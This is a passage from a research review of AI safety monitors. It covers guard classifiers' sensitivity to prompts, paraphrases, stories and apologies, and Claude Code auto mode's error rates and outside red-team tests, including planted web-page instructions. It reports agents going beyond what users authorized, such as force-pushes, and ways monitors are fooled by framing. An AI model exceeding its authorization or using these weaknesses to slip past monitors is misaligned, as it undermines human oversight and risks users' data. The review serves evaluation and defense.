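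Two guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. In one case, a guard wrote the fake news article that a user had asked for. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. Evidently, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier can still revert to answering prompts.

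### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity by scoring answers too rigidly. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on general question-answering tests. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another language model judged whether its written answers were correct.

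This argument applies to some of the results on monitors. Young's software could not read 13% to 21% of Nemotron's replies in the template test, so part of that guard's 6.8-point range probably reflects formatting, although an unreadable verdict is still a failure for an operator. The argument applies less well to the other two experiments. Hu's models wrote out their verdicts, and in the main runs the software read all but two of 8,388. Claude's unreadable verdicts were about equally common under every prompt.

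The average can also stay steady while individual results change. When people checked a sample of the answers Hua and colleagues collected, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On the hardest test, the figure was 52%.

### Following a changed policy

One explanation for Qwen3Guard's stability is that it makes little use of its instructions. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave several guards policies written by users. On the DynaBench test, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 2% of violations, while DynaGuard 8B, which was trained to follow such policies, caught 69%. This comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3Guard, because many DynaBench rules have nothing to do with safety. Zhang and colleagues, who built SafePyramid, give a ban on emojis as an example. But Qwen3Guard still caught only 26% of violations on AdaptiveSafety, Feng and colleagues'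 own test of AI agents' behavior, while DynaGuard caught 73%.

Further training can change this. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard on examples in which one policy allowed a behavior and another forbade the same behavior. The 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 59% to 89% on AdaptiveSafety and from 52% to 72% on DynaBench.

Even a classifier built for custom policies may not follow them closely. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took items that violated a policy and deleted only the rule each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, which was built for custom policies, switched in only 36%. The test may favor lenient classifiers, since one that passes most items will also pass these, and Qwen3-4B had a lower F1 than DynaGuard under the full policy (27%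 against 57%). Still, DynaGuard often kept flagging items after the rule they broke had been deleted.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should not change the verdicts. DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 2.8 points. They conclude that training on policies has weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. This conclusion seems too strong, because DynaGuard is a different size from Qwen3-4B, gave more consistent verdicts on individual items, and was still slightly more accurate after the shuffle.

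*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether monitors follow a changed policy. It tests them on 265 images under different policies. Nudity, for instance, might be acceptable in medical teaching material but not on a family site. The policy-shift score uses pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and is the percentage of pairs for which the monitor gets both verdicts right. A monitor that ignored the policy would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

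| Monitor | Type | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | Guard | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | Guard trained on changing policies | 72.1% |

The ordinary guards gave nearly the same verdict whatever the policy was. Claude scored below chance, so it must often have given an image the same verdict under different policies. Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern with text, where models changed far fewer verdicts than the new policies required. PolicyShiftGuard's lead is less certain because its developers also built the test. But on policies they had kept out of its training, it still scored about 70%, compared with 56% for Gemini.

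For an operator whose policy changes often, a prompted frontier model is usually a better choice than an ordinary guard, and a guard trained specifically on changing policies may be better still. Some guards cannot use a new policy at all. WildGuard's template has no place for one, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that WildGuard's performance dropped significantly on custom policies. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that putting rules in a prompt isn't stable enough on its own, and that operators need to evaluate the result thoroughly.

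### Averaging over several wordings

One remedy for unwanted sensitivity is to run several equivalent prompts and average the results. Zhang suggests studying this but did not test it. The published rates nevertheless allow an estimate of what it would do for a benchmark. Across the 12 prompts, DeepSeek's harmful rate had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If the prompts are typical of the wordings a researcher might choose, the average of k prompts has a standard deviation of

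8.8 / √k

This gives 4.4 points for four prompts and 2.5 for twelve. As with voting over repeated runs, the result is more repeatable but not necessarily closer to the truth.

Averaging can do more against answer-position bias, because the direction of the bias is known. Suppose a preference for option A adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of "flag" when "flag" is A, and subtracts b when it is B. Running both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels b:

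½ [ (s + b) + (s − b) ] = s

Here s is the log-odds without the bias. If a monitor gives a flag probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, corresponds to a probability of 0.71. The bias cancels only approximately if it varies from item to item, as OLMo's seems to.

Without token probabilities, an operator can combine only the verdicts. If a WildGuard item counted as flagged only when Gemma flagged it in both orders, the false-alarm rate would be at most 6%, but the miss rate would be at least 30%. If a flag in either order were enough, the miss rate would be at most 12%, but the false-alarm rate would be at least 25%. The operator could also send items to a person whenever the two orders give different verdicts, but for Gemma that would be at least 18% of WildGuard items, which is too many for most services.

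Each extra prompt also requires another run. If one monitor as large as the main model doubles the cost of a service, running four wordings would raise the cost to about five times the original. It is cheaper to compare wordings once on labeled items, keep the best one, and rerun the anchor set after any later edit, just as after a model update.

The developers of a trained classifier can instead introduce this variety during training. Song and colleagues shuffled the order and names of the policies in their training data, which raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its policy-shift score on unfamiliar policies by 9.7 points, to 57.5%. That score rose to 70.4% only after further training on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image.

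## Rewording or changing the content

An operator writes a monitor's instructions but doesn't control the messages it reads. People phrase the same request in many ways, and a new chatbot may write in a style that a classifier wasn't trained on. If a monitor responds to wording instead of meaning, its error rates can change even when its prompt and weights stay the same.

### Paraphrased answers

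*Guarding the Meaning*, by two researchers at Qualcomm, tested large and small versions of three guard models. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen and then rephrase each answer while keeping its meaning and tone. They used the same model to discard paraphrases whose meaning had changed. Each guard scored every answer and its paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The table shows how often at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

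| Guard | Original scored unsafe (0–0.25) | Original uncertain | Original scored safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips among uncertain answers are unsurprising, because a small change in score is enough to cross 0.5. The flips in the first column are more worrying, because a guard often scored some rewording of an answer as safe even when it had classified the original as unsafe with high confidence.

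These rates overstate how often a single rewording changes a verdict, because an answer counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips. With ten paraphrases, each with an independent 10% chance of flipping, an answer would count as flipped 65% of the time. The groups also seem to differ greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 answers, while rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% probably come from small groups.

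Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One set lists "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 between them. When the researchers tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Raising that share to 90% required a much stricter confidence cut-off, which would have discarded more than 93% of the pairs that were close in meaning.

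The filter's precision was probably higher in the study, where more of the candidates were genuine paraphrases. If 80% were genuine, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. The actual figure may have been lower, because a subtly altered paraphrase is harder to reject than an unrelated sentence.

The researchers also wrote a set of refusals and checked by hand that they meant the same thing. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each refusal an average safety score of about 0.96 or higher across many prompts. After some prompts, however, rewording the refusal lowered its score by more than 0.9, so the guard rated a plain refusal as almost certainly unsafe. The guard was probably classifying the prompt instead of the answer, as it did when Liu and colleagues replaced answers with blanks.

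### Training a guard to ignore wording

The Qualcomm researchers then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, which requires no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, their method chooses a target score t and minimizes the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − t|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n is the number of paraphrases. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95. The outlier, 0.95, raises the mean to 0.34, which is higher than the other four scores. In the experiments, training toward the mean removed many flips but pushed scores upward, and some guards no longer confidently flagged anything.

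The researchers' preferred method converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether the outliers are high or low. The target is the 25th percentile if they are high, as in this example, where it is 0.15, and the 75th percentile if they are low, so it stays near the main cluster of scores. Training toward this target makes the guard more consistent, but if the guard is wrong about most of the paraphrases, training will spread the mistake to the rest.

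The table shows the results before and after training. The last column covers answers rewritten in four styles that the training did not include, such as legal language and pirate talk.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flips from "safe" in new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
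| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Training clearly helped with familiar kinds of paraphrase, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six guards. But the average flip rate weights the unsafe, uncertain and safe groups equally, so it is far higher than the share of all answers that flipped.

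In the new styles, all six guards flipped less often on answers they had scored unsafe, but three flipped more often on answers they had scored safe, which means more false alarms if those answers were harmless. *Guarding the Meaning* concludes that the gains carry over to new styles, which is only partly true. Training also worsened the calibration of both Granite models, with ECE rising from 8.7% to 12.7% for the 8B version.

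ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate fell the most, but it was still right on only 49% of BeaverTails answers.

### Stories, news reports and lists

Changing the style of a text can affect classifiers more than rephrasing its sentences. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. They ran four purpose-trained classifiers on each version. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

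| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (Llama 2 13B) | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful answers when they read like stories, up from 6, an increase of 24 percentage points. That increase is hard to attribute to chance unless many verdicts also changed in the other direction. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, a much less certain change than HarmBench's. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer answer, a decrease of 2 points.

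New human labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of answers in every style, so the rewriting probably removed little of the harm. People often disagree about harm, so such high agreement suggests that the answers were clear-cut. The classifiers' errors might well be larger on ambiguous stories.

The three classifiers that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change resembles the effect of a higher threshold for flagging fiction. Operators whose users write a lot of fiction could try a separate, lower threshold for it, but this would bring back some false alarms.

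Deliberate attacks can harm a classifier's performance far more than an innocent change of style. Eiras and colleagues found some attacks that made a classifier pass every harmful answer.

### Apologetic openings

The paraphrase and restyling experiments covered only purpose-trained classifiers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 prompted models on a related task, choosing the safer of two answers. Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology usually signals a safe answer. The researchers added apologies to answers without otherwise changing their content.

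In one test, the model compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology. The correct choice was a tie. The score was the share of comparisons that the copy with the apology won minus the share that the original won. The other test used pairs of answers from different chatbots and measured how much one chatbot's win rate rose when all its answers began with an apology.

| Model | Near-identical copies | Answers from different chatbots |
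|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The other five models scored between +39 and +76 on the copies and between +1 and +12 on the realistic pairs. The effect is much smaller on realistic pairs because the answers differ in other ways that also affect the choice. Repeating the comparisons changed no chatbot's win rate by more than a point, so random variation does not explain the effect. Swapping the order of the answers had an even larger effect on some models, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

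Agreement with people did not reliably indicate robustness. The models matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models generally agreed with people more but were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. If most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a model that relies on apologies will agree with people for the wrong reason, and this weakness will appear only when a harmful answer also contains an apology.

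Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes among models. Their best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama had opposite position biases. It was more robust than most single models but still sensitive to apologies and answer order. They chose the panel after seeing how each model did on the test, so the panel might do worse on new data. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus.

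Choosing the safer of two answers is also a different task from deciding whether to flag each one. A model could rate the apologetic version as slightly safer and still flag both.

### Both kinds of monitor on the same altered answers

Very few studies test prompted monitors and purpose-trained classifiers on the same changes in wording or content, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two on a shared set of paraphrases. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has suitable material for one, with 7,040 human-labeled answers, half of them to linguistically altered requests.

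The closest comparison is in *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which added fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. Some additions changed only the tone, while others made a new claim, for example about the answer's purpose. The table shows the largest share of correct verdicts that any one addition reversed. The last column shows how often a monitor's verdicts differed across three runs on identical text.

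| Monitor | Type | Harmful answers now passed | Refusals now flagged | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | Prompted | 19.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | Prompted | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Prompted | 3.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 12.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
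| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-trained reasoner | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Neither kind of classifier was consistently better. GPT-4o-mini was most affected by an opening that sounded like a refusal, and Llama Guard 4 by a sentence that presented the answer as legitimate. Each was much less affected by the other addition, so a test that used only one would have ranked them differently depending on which it used.

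Additions that changed only the tone had small effects, reversing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some additions made monitors stricter. For example, a disclaimer led Claude to flag ten harmful answers it had previously missed.

GPT-4o-mini's weakness depended heavily on its prompt. The general prompt already included a warning that an answer could start with a refusal and still be harmful. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore framing and look only for usable harmful content, cut the flips from 19.9% to 1.7%. An operator can make that change in minutes, whereas Llama Guard 4 would probably need retraining.

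Repeated runs helped neither monitor much. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o-mini's flips only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 passed 11.9% of the harmful answers on all three runs.

gpt-oss-safeguard's strong result may come from reasoning as much as from safety training. Zhou and colleagues allowed it 4,000 tokens per verdict, but gave the prompted models 16 and Llama Guard 4 only 20. They also tested no frontier models, and none of the guards in the paraphrase and restyling studies. A person checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the monitor. The other ten were apparent refusals that did contain harmful content, so the original labels were wrong.

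### Text from new sources

A monitor may also have to classify text that nobody has altered but that differs from what its developers expected. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on text written by different language models. Perspective flagged 18.5% of the non-hateful samples from GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those from GPT-4. The likely reason is swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful samples and 53% of GPT-4's. Perspective scores toxicity in general, so some of these flags may reflect a different definition instead of a mistake, but an operator who switched chatbots would still have to deal with them.

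Lek and colleagues varied the position of a harmful phrase in prompts and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guard models did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt, although LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1.

Changing the language had less effect on one prompted monitor. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a prompted Claude model and a human annotator judged whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 for English answers, 0.82 for Chinese answers and 0.81 for answers that mixed languages. The Chinese and mixed-language groups had only 55 answers each, so the gap could be due to chance.

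#### New words

Alloula and colleagues also tested their 13 models on 194 prompts containing terms or events from after July 2024. People wrote the prompts so that a reader who did not know the new term or event could not tell whether the prompt was safe. Adding a short explanation raised average F1 by 0.06. The plain gpt-oss-20b gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

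An operator could therefore keep a glossary of new terms and add the relevant entries to a monitor's prompt. This could also work for guards that accept extra text. Adding explanations changed the verdicts of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard more than those of any other model. But the glossary would only cover terms that someone had already noticed.

#### New kinds of failure

Existing guards are hard to test on unfamiliar harms because their training data may already include those harms. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training its own guards on a deliberately limited dataset and testing them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset left out, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about failed software calls. The guards caught only 39% of the failures on average.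 Qwen3Guard's steep fall on Young's new prompts could have a similar cause, but nobody outside its developer knows exactly what its training data contained.

The researchers then added detectors that flag unfamiliar text, whether or not it looks harmful. One detector measures how far a conversation's activations x are from the average μ of the training data:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

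Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how activations normally vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where the training data varied little. Another detector uses perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Combining both detectors with a guard raised the share of failures caught to 45%, a bigger gain than came from making the guard 20 times larger.

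The false alarm rate is less clear because Feng, Srivastava and colleagues set their thresholds using harmless conversations that resembled the training data. Ordinary messages in an unfamiliar language or format could still set off the detectors, and such messages may be far more common than new kinds of harm.

#### Trained and prompted models on unfamiliar inputs

Purpose-trained models can outperform prompted ones on new material. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a model trained to decide whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask a person or refuse. It was tested on the same three-way decision in an email service that its developers had kept out of its training. The model was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76.3% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are consistent with a test of 198 cases, in which case its lead over Claude would be only nine cases.

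*UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with only 0.6 billion parameters remained competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on input formats absent from its training data. The paper does not claim that the guard can handle entirely new safety domains or policies.

### Answers that another classifier had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four purpose-trained classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on four chatbots' answers to 100 harmful requests. Many of the answers followed attempts to get around the chatbots' safety training. People labeled 6,642 of the answers. On a subset that was half harmful, the classifiers were right only slightly more than half the time.

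To save money, the researchers labeled only answers that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful, rather than a random sample. This removed nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The harmless answers that remained were all ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 answers, and a filter then keeps only those that a different classifier flagged.

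| Type of answer | All answers | Kept by the filter | Monitor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 900 | 900 | 20% |
| Plainly harmless | 8,100 | 0 | 99% |
| **Monitor's overall accuracy** | **91%** | **55%** | |

The monitor's accuracy on each type of answer is the same with and without the filter. Its overall accuracy falls from 91% to 55% only because the filter has removed the plainly harmless answers.

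StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, because it labeled every answer there as harmful. A classifier that shared most of StrongREJECT's mistakes would score about the same, even if it wasn't guessing at random. The four classifiers shared many mistakes. When any three were wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too.

Moving the threshold would not fix the weakness on these answers, because the classifiers' scores hardly separated the harmful answers from the harmless ones. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the type of attack. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. For requests sent without any attack, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

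The published percentages for the full dataset appear to be swapped. The paper lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The size of the balanced subset, 2,746, also fits the counts, since it requires 1,373 harmful answers. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the answers it had flagged.

Schwinn and colleagues labeled no answers that StrongREJECT had passed, so their data cannot show how the four classifiers would perform on ordinary traffic. They also did not test whether prompted monitors would have done better. The result is more relevant to systems that use one classifier to select content for another. The second classifier receives mainly content that the first has flagged, and its accuracy on a normal benchmark may greatly overstate its accuracy on that content. An operator can check this by labeling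 a sample of the content the first classifier flags and measuring the second classifier's errors on it.

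## Monitors of AI agents in use

Several AI companies now run their monitors in two stages. A fast check screens everything, and a slower one reviews only what the first flagged. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a prompted monitor of this kind.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for permission before each edit or command, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

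### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, many actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the monitor, which at launch was a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt has more than 20 default rules, which users can edit, for blocking actions such as mass deletion or sending internal data to outside services.

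In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs yes or no in a single token. If it allows the action, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the same model processes the same text again, this time reasoning before its final verdict. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person.

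The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so the agent could not argue the monitor into a bad decision. It also removed the output of the agent's commands, which can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Restoring both made the monitor worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

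### Auto mode's error rates

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes branches on a shared server. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

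| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so

share caught = share flagged by stage 1 × share of those confirmed by stage 2

The first stage flagged 93.4% of overeager actions and the second stage released 11% of those, so together they caught 83% (0.934 × 0.89). The second stage also released about 95% of the false alarms it read. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were overeager, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through ten more overeager actions. That may be a good trade for routine coding, but not where one deleted database would do more harm than thousands of interruptions.

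The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so it contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these 52 actions, so its 6.6% miss rate is probably an underestimate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but each change made the monitor worse overall.

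### People and the monitor on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

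The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

They gave the same verdict on 247 commands, or 23.5%. With these blocking rates, chance alone would produce 21.6% agreement, so

κ = (0.235 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.02

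Kappa was close to the highest value possible, given that the testers blocked 14% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. With rates that far apart, they had to disagree about most of the commands. Even if auto mode's 937 blocks had included all 143 commands that the testers blocked, kappa would have been only 0.04.

Agreement with inattentive reviewers is a poor test of a monitor. Every command in the table was dangerous, so a monitor that matched the testers perfectly would have had a kappa of 1 and missed 86% of the commands. Similarly, if a company used its customers' approvals as correct labels, a monitor could score well by repeating their mistakes. The miss rates, 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode, are much more informative. But Anthropic reports no false-alarm rates from this experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

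The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This resembles rater drift within a single session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If careless testers clicked through more requests, they would make up more of the late group, and part of the decline would not be due to fatigue.

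The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers with a real database to protect would presumably read more carefully. Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone does not show that they are inattentive, because most requests are harmless. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

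Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. But even reviewers who caught six times as many commands as these testers would have caught fewer than auto mode did.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

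The second company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions planted in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to stop. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

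*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found that it let through 81% of unsafe actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's sample. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the user's goal was clear but the request did not specify which systems the agent could touch or how much damage was acceptable.

The *Measuring the Permission Gate* scenarios target the question of consent, which Anthropic had already identified as the monitor's main weakness, so this result is not an estimate of the miss rate on ordinary work. The scenarios also exposed a gap in the design. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that never reached the monitor, so auto mode missed every unsafe one among them. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the scenarios involved higher risk.

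#### Harm that the command does not reveal

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with trained classifiers on the same agent tasks. The study used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so its results are more about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's models.

One benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a normal request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password. The other, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. The table covers some of the tested systems.

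| Monitor | Type | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | Prompted | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-trained reasoner | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper | Prompted, with observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

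Auto mode's lead over Qwen3Guard on SABER is small enough to be due to chance. On YoloFS-Ext, neither prompting nor safety training helped much, because the text didn't show whether a command was harmful. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A monitor that reads only the request and the command cannot tell these cases apart, so stricter instructions would make it block harmless and harmful commands more often.

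Caper, which Wu and colleagues built, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A prompted model then reads a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to reach the internet. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier copy. With the report, the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts of the dangerous tasks, compared with 61.8% for the same model without it. Fewer dangerous tasks also ended in harm when the model had the report.

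Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper. A malicious tool could try to detect the isolated copy and delay its harmful behavior. But for hidden harms like these, the evidence a monitor received mattered far more than how its developers had built it.

### Three kinds of monitor on high-stakes conversations

Activation probes use the internal state of the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues compared them with prompted and fine-tuned language models at recognizing high-stakes conversations, in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. This task differs slightly from most safety monitoring, because a worried patient's question may be high-stakes without being harmful. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The researchers trained the probes and fine-tuned models on synthetic conversations, then tested them and the prompted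 models on six other datasets.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags and 36% of the language model's would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that probes and most of the language models could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

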